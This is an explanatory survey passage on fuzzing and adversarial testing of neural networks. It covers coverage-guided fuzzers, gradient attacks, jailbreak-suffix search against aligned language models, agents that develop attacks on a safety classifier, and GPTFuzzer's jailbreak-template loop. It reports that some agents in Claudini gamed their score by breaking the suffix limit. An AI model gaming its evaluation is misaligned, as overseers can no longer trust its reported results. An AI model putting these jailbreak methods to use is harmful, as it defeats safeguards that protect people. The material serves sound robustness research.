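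Pei and colleagues justify counting units by arguing that each unit tends to learn its own rule, so activating more units tests more rules. As evidence, they compared pairs of digit images in a network of 268 units, where each image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 active units in common, and two images of different digits had 46. This shows that similar images produce similar activations, but not that each unit holds a separate rule, which the comparison with lines of code requires.

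### Disagreement as an oracle

Pei and colleagues also needed their tool, DeepXplore, to recognise wrong answers without a person labelling every image. Like the library fuzzers, it uses differential testing, but it compares separately trained networks instead of two implementations of one function. The team used three networks with different designs for each task.

The search starts from an input x that all the networks put in the same class c. DeepXplore picks one network, j, and changes x step by step in the direction that increases

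Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers every network except j. Raising this sum keeps the other networks on the original answer, while the second term pushes network j away from it. In the last term, f_n is the activation of a unit that no test has activated yet. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. All three terms have gradients, so the tool can calculate which change to the input increases the total most.

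An unrestricted search could produce meaningless images, so the team limited the changes it could make. In one setting it could only lighten or darken the whole image, and in another it could only add small black rectangles, like dirt on a lens. For Android malware, it could add entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists its permissions and components) but not remove any, so that the app would still work.

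DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs for each network and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. In one, a driving network that had turned left at a bend turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

As with the libraries, a disagreement does not show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues let the majority decide. The method misses mistakes that all the networks share, and networks trained on the same data probably share many. It also has trouble finding disagreements between networks that are too similar. When two digit readers had training sets that differed by one image in 60,000, the search stopped after 1,000 steps without finding a disagreement. The method also requires several good networks for the same task, which *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) considers impractical for state-of-the-art models.

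Pei and colleagues measured the effect of the coverage term by running DeepXplore on MNIST three times with it and three times without it. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They argue that the inputs became more diverse, which matters more than the count because a thousand tiny variations on one picture may all expose the same fault. That is a fair point about counting, but they measure diversity as the average distance between each new image and its seed. This shows that the images changed more, and they could have changed more while exposing the same fault.

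*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the faults credited to high coverage more likely come from the part of the search that looks directly for wrong answers. This is a simpler explanation for results like these, and DeepXplore's figures fit it well.

### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that was hard to exhaust and worked on any kind of network. Instead of counting units one at a time, TensorFuzz compares the whole list of activations, the activation vector, with those it has seen before. It starts with a corpus of at least one valid input and repeats these steps:

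1. Choose an input from the corpus. Recent additions have the best chance, and the chance falls exponentially with age.
2. Mutate it. For images, add random noise, with a cap on the total change if the tester wants one. For text, delete, insert or replace one character at random.
3. Run the network and record the activations. The last layer before the final probabilities, or the layer before that, is often enough.
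4. Check a property that the tester has stated, such as "no output is NaN". If the input violates it, save the input as a failure.
5. Find the nearest stored activation vector. If it lies farther away than a set distance L, add the new input to the corpus.

Suppose L is 1 and the stored vectors are (0, 0) and (3, 4). A mutant with activations (0.6, 0) is 0.6 from the nearest stored vector, so TensorFuzz drops it. A mutant at (3, 0) is 3 from the first vector and 4 from the second, so it joins the corpus. TensorFuzz needs this minimum distance because almost any change to an image changes the activations a little, and a fuzzer that accepted every new vector would keep nearly every mutant. But L is as arbitrary as the threshold in neuron coverage, and the tester has to tune it.

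The first test looked for NaN, the "not a number" value. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula for the loss. It was 98% accurate, and no image in MNIST produced a NaN. TensorFuzz found one in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Fuzzing suits this search because the oracle is unambiguous and gradients are little help, since there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being a NaN. But the fault is in a formula that a person wrote, and the trained weights only determine which inputs trigger it.

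The second test compared a network with a less precise copy of itself. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it fits on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow cut a digit classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz then found a nearby image on which the two versions disagreed, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. This result is useful to anyone who ships a compressed model after checking only its accuracy. It is less clear how many of the images were fair tests, because if pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 can turn black into mid-grey.

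The last test was on a small language model that had learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The model was not supposed to repeat a word too often or produce any of ten forbidden words. After 24 hours, both TensorFuzz and random search had made it repeat itself. TensorFuzz had also made it produce six of the forbidden words, compared with one for random search. Each method was run only once, so the difference could be partly due to luck.

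All three tests compare guided search with unguided search, so they are some of the best evidence that coverage guidance helps. But Odena and Goodfellow do not specify whether the random search could build on its own earlier mutants, as TensorFuzz does. If it always went back to the original images, the guided search may have done better only because its changes could accumulate.

### Changing the picture but keeping the label

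TensorFuzz tests for narrow properties, such as whether a network returns NaN, and few people test a photo classifier mainly for that. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used a broader oracle that needs no second network. If a mutated picture still looks like the same thing to a person, the network's answer should stay the same.

The mutations therefore have to preserve what the picture shows. DeepHunter has eight mutations. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels around (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). It applies at most one of the second kind to any image, because several in a row can easily change what the picture shows, as when repeated rotations turn a 6 into a 9.

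DeepHunter can change an image's pixels repeatedly, but it limits how far the mutant can differ from its reference image. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels differ, those pixels may take any value. Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β × 255, where 255 is the full range from black to white. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, for example, a mutant of a 784-pixel digit could have up to 78 pixels changed to any value, or any number of pixels changed by up to 50 levels each. After a rotation or a shift, the pixels no longer line up with the original, so DeepHunter uses the rotated or shifted image as the new reference.

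In the published version of *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that 98% of the mutants kept their meaning. The other 2% can still make up a large share of the apparent faults, because a network is especially likely to give a wrong answer on a ruined image. If it gave the wrong answer on 5 mutants in 100, and 2 of those 100 were ruined, up to 2 of the 5 apparent faults (40%) could be bad test images.

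DeepHunter accepts different coverage criteria as plug-ins, most of them refinements of neuron coverage from an earlier project called DeepGauge. In the 2018 experiments, Xie and colleagues ran it for 24 hours with each of six criteria on each of seven image classifiers:

| Criterion | What a test has to reach | Average coverage, before and after | Failing inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A unit's activation above a threshold | 28.3% → 33.9% | 19,500 |
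| k-multisection | Each of k equal slices of the range a unit showed in training | 28.8% → 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Neuron boundary | Activations above or below that range | 0.4% → 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | Activations above that range | 0.2% → 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | A place among the k most active units in a layer | 41.4% → 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | A place among the k least active units in a layer | 28.2% → 32.2% | 54,200 |

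Plain neuron coverage led to the fewest failures. The size of the rise in coverage is a poor predictor of the number of failures. K-multisection coverage rose by 47 percentage points and led to the second-fewest failures, while bottom-k coverage rose by four points and led to the most. On the smallest network, bottom-k coverage was 49.8% both before and after the search, yet the search found 8,600 failing inputs, more than with any other criterion on that network.

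When guided by neuron coverage, DeepHunter found no failures in a 70-layer network called ResNet-20. After 24 batches, no mutant activated anything new, so the fuzzer stopped keeping them. From then on, it could only apply single, small mutations to the images it already had, which weren't enough to make the network fail. A coverage criterion may therefore help mainly by accepting enough mutants for small changes to build up. A fuzzer that kept one mutant in ten at random might do as well, but the experiment did not test one.

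The 2019 version compared DeepHunter with TensorFuzz. DeepHunter reached higher coverage and found more failures, of more kinds. On MobileNet, a network designed for phones, it caught four times as many quantisation errors when it aimed for activations outside the range seen in training. This makes sense, since low precision is most likely to cause errors at unusual values. But the two tools also differ in their mutations and how they choose seeds. Xie and colleagues found that choosing a varied set of seeds mattered more than choosing recent ones, which is what TensorFuzz does. The comparison therefore shows that DeepHunter is the better fuzzer, but not how much of its lead comes from coverage.

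### Does more coverage find more faults?

Even for ordinary programs, researchers disagree about how well code coverage predicts the number of bugs a set of tests will find. Several teams have directly tested how well coverage predicts failures in neural networks, and most of their results suggest it is a poor predictor.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three standard methods for making adversarial examples, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks. For every network they computed eight coverage measures on the usual test images. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change to an input must be to flip the network's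 answer.

They compared the two with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of networks and checks whether the one with higher coverage is also the more robust:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of −0.2 means that 40% of pairs agree and 60% disagree. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared on only one of the two datasets.

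This counts against using coverage to grade a network. It is less relevant to using coverage to find faults, because Dong and colleagues held the test images fixed and varied the network, while a tester usually has one network and many possible sets of tests.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to two gradient attacks, which search for a small change that makes a network fail. The term rewards a more even spread of activations within a layer, and giving it more weight raises neuron coverage. With different settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks and checked whether the suites with higher coverage fooled the network more often. They calculated 64 correlations, one for each combination of the eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

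Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images (in 44 of 64 correlations) and, in 21 of 64, with predictions concentrated in fewer classes. As the weight on the new term rose from zero to 100,000, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to build an effective test suite. Their evidence that raising coverage doesn't help seems stronger than their evidence that it hurts. Adding any second goal to an attack leaves less room to optimise the first, so some drop in success was likely. At every threshold above zero, the correlations between coverage and attack success average between −0.08 and 0.09, which is close to no relationship. They say neuron coverage is a poor thing to maximise, but they don't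 consider it useless.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided search with gradient attacks. They found that effective adversarial examples often do not raise coverage, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would not keep them for further mutation. The coverage-guided tools also tended to make larger changes that people could see. Yan and colleagues liken this to giving a program an input it was never meant to accept, where a failure is weak evidence of a fault.

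The analogy with code coverage may fail because a unit's activation varies continuously, and crossing a threshold may change nothing important. Executing a new statement, by contrast, is a discrete event that usually means the program is doing something new. What the network has learned may also depend on the pattern across the whole activation vector, which a count of active units ignores.

These studies provide little evidence on whether coverage finds more serious faults, because they count all wrong answers equally, whether a misread digit or a car steering into a guardrail.

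### Retraining on what the fuzzer found

A tester might still value coverage if the failures it turned up were especially useful for repair. In an encouraging early result, Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's failing inputs to the training data of three networks that read digits. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images. But this gain was in accuracy on ordinary images, which doesn't establish that the networks became more resistant to attack.

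To test whether raising coverage makes a network more robust, Yan and colleagues selected the adversarial examples that raised coverage most, added them to the training data in ten batches of 250, and retrained the network after each batch. Coverage rose steadily, but robustness did not. Dong and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between the gains in coverage and robustness after retraining. They suggest that retraining may in effect produce a new network.

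One finding favours the coverage-driven tools. Networks that Yan and colleagues retrained on coverage-guided images resisted further images of that kind but remained vulnerable to gradient attacks, while networks trained against gradient attacks still failed on coverage-guided images. One possible reason is that a gradient attack makes small changes to pixel values, whereas DeepHunter also blurs and rotates the image.

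*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of this work, tested that explanation. It confirmed that gradient methods were better at finding failures. It then limited the coverage-driven search to differentiable transformations, which gradient methods can also use. Retraining on inputs found by gradient methods still did not repair the faults that the coverage-driven search had found.

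So a developer who tests and retrains only with gradient attacks will leave some failures in place, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of search. It is a weaker reason to measure coverage, because a search with the same mutations and no coverage measure might find the same failures. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* comes closest to settling this. It tests a system that detects people in crowds, and compares retraining it on images that made it fail with retraining it only on such images that also raised coverage. Retraining made the detector more robust, but there was no evidence that the coverage condition helped.

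### Better criteria, and language models

Defenders of coverage can reply that these experiments are mostly evidence against crude measures. Activating a unit tests very little if the unit has almost no influence on the answer. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) therefore identify the units in a layer that contribute most to the network's decisions, and count only the combinations of activation levels that the tests produce in those units. With six important units and three levels each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so a handful of images can't cover them all.

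*NPC* (2022), short for neuron path coverage, extends the idea across layers by tracing the units in each layer that mattered most to a decision and treating them as a path, like a path through the branches of a program. Two images that activate the same number of units can then count as different tests if the network classified them through different paths.

Other criteria look at how an input compares with the training data. One measure of this kind, distance-based surprise adequacy, is a ratio:

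DSA(x) = distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class / distance to the nearest training example of any other class

The distances are between activation vectors. If the network classifies an image as a 4, and the image's activations are 2 away from those of the nearest training 4 and 8 away from those of the nearest other digit, the ratio is 0.25 and the image is unremarkable. If the distances are 6 and 3, the ratio is 2. The image then resembles another digit more than a 4, and a person should probably look at it. Ranking images by this ratio is a sensible way to decide which to label first, whether or not the ratio works as a coverage target.

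Yan et al. (2020), led by a different Yan, compared several criteria on three measures of test effectiveness and reached a more favorable conclusion than the studies above. They found that structural criteria, which count active units, and non-structural ones, such as surprise, complement each other, so a tester may gain by using both.

These criteria address the complaint that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy, but they don't necessarily predict robustness. Dong and colleagues included surprise measures among the eight they tested and found no positive link with robustness there either. The debate continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), which critically reviews, with new experiments, a criterion based on how each layer's activations are distributed.

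Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. The largest that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested had 563,210 units. Language models raise two further problems for coverage. A model computes new activations for every token, so longer prompts tend to cover more units simply because of their length. Text also has no equivalent of darkening a photograph slightly without changing the right answer. Even a one-letter edit can turn "now" into "not", which may change the right answer.

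TensorFuzz partly avoided the first problem by comparing the model's internal state only once, after it had read the whole prompt. Its result of six forbidden words to one is weak evidence that coverage can guide a search through text, since it comes from a single run on a toy model. A coverage criterion for today's language models would have to help a fuzzer find more failures than the same mutations find without it, in the same number of queries. Most criteria for image models failed this test or were never put to it. Showing that harmful prompts activate different units from ordinary ones would not be enough, because that could help detect known attacks, but a fuzzer needs a signal that leads it to new failures.

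## Using gradients to search for failing inputs

A fuzzer for ordinary code has little information about how close an input is to triggering a bug. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that raises 3 to the power a + b and has a bug in the branch for results from 1 up to 2. The program behaves the same way whether an input misses that branch narrowly or by a wide margin, so the fuzzer can do little except try again at random. She and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which branches an input would reach. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so their fuzzer could follow the gradient to promising inputs. In ten programs, it found 31 unknown bugs that other fuzzers had missed.

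When the target is a neural network, the tester doesn't need a stand-in because backpropagation can compute the target's own gradient. DeepXplore used this gradient to find inputs on which networks disagree, but an attacker who has the weights (a white-box attacker) can use it to search directly for inputs that the network gets wrong.

### Many small changes in one direction

An attacker can leave the weights alone and change the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step, which they call the fast gradient sign method:

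x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is the right answer, θ is the weights and J is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel goes up or down by the same small amount ε. In the best-known example, the image is a photograph of a panda, and ε is about the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network confidently classifies it as a gibbon. With a larger ε of 0.1, the method made another network misclassify 87% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97%.

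A single weighted sum shows why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose the sum has 10,000 inputs, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. Changing one input in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so changing all 10,000 inputs this way raises it by 1.0.

Now suppose he picks the directions at random. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net effect is typically the size of √10,000 = 100 single changes, which moves the score by 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Both methods change every position by the same amount, but following the gradient has 100 times the effect. For an image with n positions, the advantage is a factor of √n, so it grows with the size of the image.

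This is why blind mutation is weak against learned components. If the answer flips when the score moves by 0.1, the gradient method needs only a tenth of the permitted change. With randomly chosen signs, the change in score would have to be ten standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in 10²³ tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't use the score. A fuzzer that did could find all the signs by testing the inputs one at a time, but this would take 10,000 runs, whereas backpropagation takes one.

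Goodfellow and colleagues also tested random noise as a defence. Networks trained on digits with noise added to every pixel still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% for a network trained on unmodified digits. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced the error to 18%.

They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, but this explanation has not held up well. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within small regions of its input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions. The network is also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The calculation above still holds, because it only requires the gradient to be a good guide over a short distance.

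For longer distances, attackers take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

x(next) = clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the clip function brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterated version to a 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues. Researchers usually call this kind of attack projected gradient descent. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can reverse the sign of the step to lower the loss for that answer.

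### From pixels to tokens

A search cannot adjust a token in small steps, the way it can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51. The numbers that the model looks up for each token do have gradients. But Kolter (2023) explains in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a search changing these numbers freely ends at a point that matches no token, so nobody could type the result.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a suffix, a short run of tokens that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The search only raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. It doesn't need to specify the harmful answer, because the models tested usually went on to give one once they had agreed.

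Greedy coordinate gradient search starts by adding an arbitrary suffix to the prompt. For each position in the suffix, it uses the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the loss. These estimates are unreliable because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The search therefore uses them only to shortlist replacements. It then picks a few hundred single-token swaps from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats.

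If the suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, and a round that tests 512 of them covers less than 0.1%. The method is partly fuzzing, because it still has to run each candidate to find out whether it works, but the gradient makes the candidates much better than random ones.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used the same gradients but considered only one position in each round. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model produce an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, an open model, the new search succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. The new search could also optimise one suffix for many requests at once. A suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2.

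### Attacks that transfer

This search needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools others. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and then used them on closed ones. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 harmful requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. With the single suffix that transferred best to GPT-3.5, the rates were 47.4% and 29.1%. They rose to 86.6% and 46.9% when the team tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked. By the same measure, Google's PaLM-2 complied with 66.0% and Anthropic's Claude 2 with 2.1%.

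These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Transfer improved at first as the search ran longer, then declined, apparently because the suffix became too specialised to the models it was optimised on. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why the GPT models were so susceptible. Kolter doubts that this explains the results on other companies' models, and thinks the most likely cause is that all of them were trained on much the same text.

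### Defences that hide the gradient

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains why hiding a classifier's gradient doesn't stop gradient-based attacks. Suppose a classifier reports only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture now has no visible effect on the output, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring it closer to "cat". But the classifier still misclassifies the same pictures as before. The attacker can train a substitute model on the classifier's answers, use the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples, and rely on those examples transferring to the original classifier.

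Researchers call this gradient masking, and it often happens by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had reportedly performed well against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven, when used without other protection, left the network with 0% accuracy under attack.

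One common defence cleans the image with a filter that has no usable gradient before classifying it. Since the filter's output closely resembles its input, the attacker can run the filter normally in the forward pass and treat it as doing nothing during backpropagation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps. Other defences change the image at random each time, so the gradient keeps changing. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image.

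Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, most of which involve a stronger attack doing worse than a weaker one. An attack with many steps should not do worse than one with a single step, and random sampling should not find failures that a gradient search misses. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed, since he could replace it entirely, so a failure in that case means the search is at fault.

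Any of these signs makes a defence suspect, but their absence is only weak evidence that it works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although some masked defences pass it. A credible evaluation therefore needs adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

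### AI agents that write attack algorithms

Designing an attack for every new defence takes expert time. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave the job to AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6. Instead of writing attack prompts themselves, the agents wrote search algorithms, in the tradition of greedy coordinate gradient search, that looked for suffixes. An agent started with the code and results of 33 existing methods. It proposed a new variant, ran it on a fixed computing budget, read the score and tried again, about 100 times in each run.

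The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that other systems can block the unsafe ones. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request. The team tested them on 40 requests that the agent had not seen, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The best existing method got 19 of the 40 past the model (48%), and the best new one got 32 (80%). A separate run by another agent reached 75%. The best existing method had done better than the new ones on the training request but generalised less well.

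The second experiment was a harder test of generality. The agent developed algorithms for making three small models produce random strings of tokens, a task with no practical use. The team then used these algorithms to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection, output one harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method, even after automatic tuning. The new algorithm still needed the target's gradients, because the team had transferred the search procedure and not a finished suffix.

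An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reports 40% against at most 10% in the first experiment, and 100% against 56% in the second. The existing methods do much better in the later version, so the size of the lead seems to depend heavily on how well the researchers run them.

The agents invented little and made most of their progress by combining and tuning published ideas. An agent that started with only one method did far worse, even with internet access. Some agents also cheated. Late in one run, an agent lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds. This improved its score on the training request but not its results on the held-out requests, which revealed that the apparent progress wasn't real.

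*Claudini* argues that automated attack research should be the minimum test for any new defence. This is convincing, because the test takes fairly few resources and a defence that fails it is clearly not robust. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness, because the agents depended on a library of known attacks. A defence that blocks all of them in a new way might also defeat an agent that recombines them. On AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark of defences for image classifiers, the best agents broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 21% of real ones. Newer agents would probably do better, and other groups are building similar systems. In *AutoRISE* (2026), for instance, an agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreak prompts and keeps the changes that raise its score.

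### Bugs or features?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects how to repair a network. Some consider them bugs, accidental blind spots in a particular set of weights, but then it is hard to explain why an input that fools one network often fools others. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares this with ordinary software, where different hastily written programs would be unlikely to contain the same bug.

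Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks learn real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they distinguish two properties:

useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

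E is the average over the data, and δ is any change the attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature tends to have the same sign as the label, and a robustly useful feature still does after the attacker has made the worst permitted change. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats could be useful without being robust, because a small change to the pixels could erase or reverse it. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

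To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did the same for a whole training set, which would look mislabelled to a person. Then they trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10. When they had chosen the wrong labels at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It still reached 43.7% in a harder version, where all images of a given class got the same wrong label, so that learning from what a person could see in them would lead to wrong answers. The alterations must therefore have contained information about what real cats look like.

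*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objects that a network can learn from another model's wrong labels without any adversarial alterations, so the new network may only be copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. This rules out copying weights, so they conclude that the old network must be passing on useful features, as they had proposed. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open how useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

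*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, it would be hard to remove them without damaging the robust features they belong to.

But some adversarial examples are bugs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that do not come from any pattern in the data. They fool one network but not others trained in the same way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained networks on examples of this kind. The networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3% or lower, about what guessing would give. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted in their original paper that both kinds could exist.

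Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and tested them on each successful adversarial example. If the copies' answers also changed, the attack had probably used a shared feature. If their outputs hardly changed, it had probably exploited a bug in the original network's weights. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its full range, about 40% of the examples hardly affected the copies. At 8/255, that share was 0.2%. Bugs therefore matter mainly when the attacker can make only very small changes.

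Fixing a bug should not make a network perform worse, since the bug does not help it perform well. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it cut the share of apparent bugs from 40% to 16%. But it did not make the features harder to manipulate, and at 8/255 the network's accuracy was still below 1%.

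A non-robust feature is harder to repair because the network is doing what its training rewarded. More data of the same kind would reward it again. The developer has to change the goal, usually through adversarial training, which finds the worst permitted change to each example and trains on the result:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

In the same experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. Someone also has to decide beforehand which changes δ should not matter. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained against changes that are small by one measure has only limited protection against changes that are small by another. The formula is a partial specification, and the network may still fail on changes it does not cover.

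*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a third explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others that overlap with it. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, and their small effects add up on the feature the attacker wants to change, much as 10,000 small changes did in the weighted sum. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence for a real image classifier is indirect, because nobody can yet directly measure or control superposition in one.

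Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this to the features account. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, so fewer features shared its units. This result is less striking than it looks because the attack could change an input by several times the full strength of a weak feature, and the network could hardly have kept the weak features under those conditions. If the explanation also holds for real networks, it would account for the lost accuracy, since a network that represents fewer features has less to base its answers on. A larger network might then be both accurate and robust, but it would need more computation.

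## Mutating prompts to find failures in language models

Most people who test a commercial language model can only send it text and read the reply, so they have no gradients or activations to guide their search for failures. They also can't tell from a refusal how close the prompt came to working.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AFL's loop to test language models in *GPTFUZZER*. Language models mutate the prompts and detect failures, replacing AFL's random byte changes and crash signals. For the peer-reviewed version, *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024), they renamed the tool and ran each experiment five times.

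### The loop

GPTFuzzer mutates jailbreak templates, pieces of text that set up a scenario and leave a gap for a question. The same template can then carry many different questions. The pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online, and each round has five steps:

1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Have a language model (GPT-3.5) alter it.
3. Put in a question that the target should refuse, and send the result to the target.
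4. Have a judge model decide whether the reply is a jailbreak.
5. If it is, add the new template to the pool. If not, discard it.

GPTFuzzer prompts GPT-3.5 to write a new template in the same style, merge two templates, or add to, shorten or rephrase one. AFL's random byte changes would turn a template into nonsense, which seldom gets past a model's safety training. GPT-3.5's output is partly random, so the same instruction can produce a different template each time.

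To choose a template, the fuzzer has to balance those that have worked against those it has hardly tried. Gamblers face the same problem with a row of slot machines, so rules for solving it are called bandit rules. The one that Yu and colleagues took from earlier fuzzers gives each template an upper-confidence score:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward, N is the number of rounds, n is how often the fuzzer has chosen this template, and c sets how much to favour rarely chosen templates. Suppose c is 0.5 and the pool holds two templates, A and B. After 100 rounds, the fuzzer has chosen A 80 times with an average reward of 0.30, and B 20 times with an average of 0.20. A scores 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47 and B scores 0.20 + 0.33 = 0.53, so the fuzzer chooses B despite its lower average reward. If B then earns no reward five times in a row, its score drops to 0.46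 and the fuzzer goes back to A.

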